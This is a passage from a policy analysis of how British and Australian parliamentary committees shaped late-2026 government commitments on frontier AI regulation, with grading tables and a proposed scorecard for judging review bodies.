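On 10 November, two weeks before the Australian committee's final report, ministers announced that they would legislate six duties for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists them: maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated rules. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Ministers did not publish a draft law, a start date or a definition of a frontier AI company, and the size of the penalties is undecided.

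Britain made its main announcement on 30 November, when Andy Burnham appeared before the Commons Liaison Committee. According to 10 Downing Street, he wants governments to agree on four principles: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the wrong hands. He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit that Britain will host. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the summit's dates as 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

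Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent but did not announce an AI safety bill or an AI regulator. He did promise to pass a cyber security bill that would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours. This would help a hospital that an AI agent had attacked, but it would not require the agent's developer to disclose its role. His emphasis on a global agreement is also in tension with the business committee's warning that international negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

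The table applies the grades from the draft rules to six of the committees' recommendations, as things stood at the start of December 2026.

| Recommendation | What had happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI bill with a separate regulator (Commons business committee) | No bill announced, reply due in January | Awaiting reply |
| Objectives for Britain's G20 presidency within three months (same committee) | Four principles and a summit date, but no assessment of options for a treaty | On course |
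| AI bill with a single regulator (Joint Committee on Human Rights) | No bill announced by 30 November, two weeks after the reply was due | Off course |
| Compulsory incident reporting (Australian joint committee) | Government will legislate, no draft yet | On course |
| Independent evaluation of models (same committee) | Government will legislate, no draft yet | On course |
| Early access to new models for Australia's signals intelligence agency (same committee) | Not among the six announced duties | Awaiting reply |

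The G20 recommendation is the easiest to judge because the business committee asked for a document by 18 February 2027 setting out negotiating priorities, responsible ministers and milestones. Burnham has supplied some of the priorities and milestones, so the committee can ask in February for whatever is still missing.

### How much credit the committees deserve

Three kinds of evidence help show whether a committee persuaded a government or only agreed with it. One is what the government was planning before the committee reported, and another is whether it copied details that only the committee had proposed. The best is testimony or documents from inside government showing why ministers acted, but these often take years to appear.

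Piper Alderman found that each of the six Australian duties reflected a recommendation in the committee's October letter. This match alone may make the committee look more successful than it was, because the government had already announced some of its plans. In July, before the committee existed, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests*. Two law firms noticed at once that the standards would be binding. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* described a change from voluntary standards to a mandatory national framework, with legislation expected early in 2027, and Clayton Utz, in *From Principles to Power Points*, considered this the most significant change. According to UA.News, the government had also said before the October letter that its legislation would cover frontier models.

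The Medicare breach is another likely cause. After it became public, the government commissioned a rapid review from its own agencies and accepted all 18 recommendations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review proposed time limits for reporting AI incidents. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the review went further than the announced duties by proposing that the government consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. Ministers would probably have introduced compulsory incident reporting even if the committee had never met.

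The committee's more distinctive ideas have had less success so far. The November announcement did not mention giving intelligence agencies early access to models. The committee wanted independent experts to work inside AI companies, but officials said the government's own AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. The announcement also left out the committee's proposed limits on how regulators could use incident reports, although ministers agreed to explore a similar idea from the rapid review. If the eventual law includes embedded experts or early access, the evidence that the committee influenced it will be much stronger.

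The committee probably made the November measures somewhat more detailed and easier to pass. Because a Liberal had co-signed its letter, ministers could expect little resistance to the duties from the main opposition party, which is the attraction of bipartisan reports that Monk described. The adviser's marks on the draft letter make even this modest claim hard to test.

The Commons business committee deserves little credit for Burnham's announcement. Its report had only just appeared, and Burnham attributed his concern to AISI and to his conversations with the heads of AI companies. The cyberattack on the welfare department had given him another reason to act. The Liaison Committee may have affected the timing somewhat, since a Prime Minister who must answer committee chairs' questions on a fixed date has a reason to arrive with something to announce.

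If a British AI bill appears, it will be difficult to separate the human rights committee's influence from the business committee's, though the bill's details would help. Bans on particular uses of AI and duties along the whole supply chain would point to the human rights committee, and a power to pause training would point to the business committee. For now, ministers seem to be moving slowly on both. In autumn 2026, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the government still had no AI bill and had rejected the idea of an emergency "kill switch" for AI models. The human rights committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

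### A scorecard for review bodies

An assessor can use the four parts of good oversight to judge a review body without relying on its acceptance rate. The thresholds below are placeholders.

| Part | Evidence to collect | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right subjects | The inquiries the body opened and rejected, compared with the serious problems that outsiders could have known about | It examined most of those problems | It avoided a serious one because the answer might embarrass somebody |
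| True findings | All the main findings and a random 20 of the others, checked against later documents | At least 19 of the 20 hold, and every main finding does | A main finding was wrong, and the body did not correct it |
| Timely reports | The dates of findings and of the decisions they concerned | Findings arrived before the decision and were still accurate then | Most arrived after the decision |
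| Consequences | The register of recommendations, plus evidence of why people acted | Addressees carried out several important ones, at least partly because of the body | They carried out only what they had already planned |

The assessor should not add the four grades together, because a body that publishes false findings quickly and gets ministers to act on them is worse than one that nobody listens to. Even if 10% of a body's lesser findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 would miss all the errors about 12% of the time. Someone who has never sat on the body or worked for it should do the grading, and the body should publish the result.

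Most of the 2026 work is too recent for a full assessment, but some provisional grades are possible.

| Part | Commons business committee | Australian joint committee |
|---|---|---|
| Right subjects | Good, since all ten gaps concern the control of AI risks | Mixed, since the core frontier safeguards were a small part of 13 areas |
| True findings | Good so far on AISI's lack of power, which officials confirmed, and otherwise too early to judge | Too early to judge |
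| Timely reports | Good, since ministers have not yet decided on a bill | Good, since the letter arrived before ministers announced the new duties |
| Consequences | None clearly attributable to the report yet | Six matching duties, with uncertain credit |

The grades for consequences are the most likely to change. In Britain, the assessor should review them after the government replies in January 2027 and again after it announces its bills for the next session. In Australia, the draft law will be more informative than another ministerial statement, because it will show whether ministers kept the details of the committee's proposals after companies lobbied against those details.
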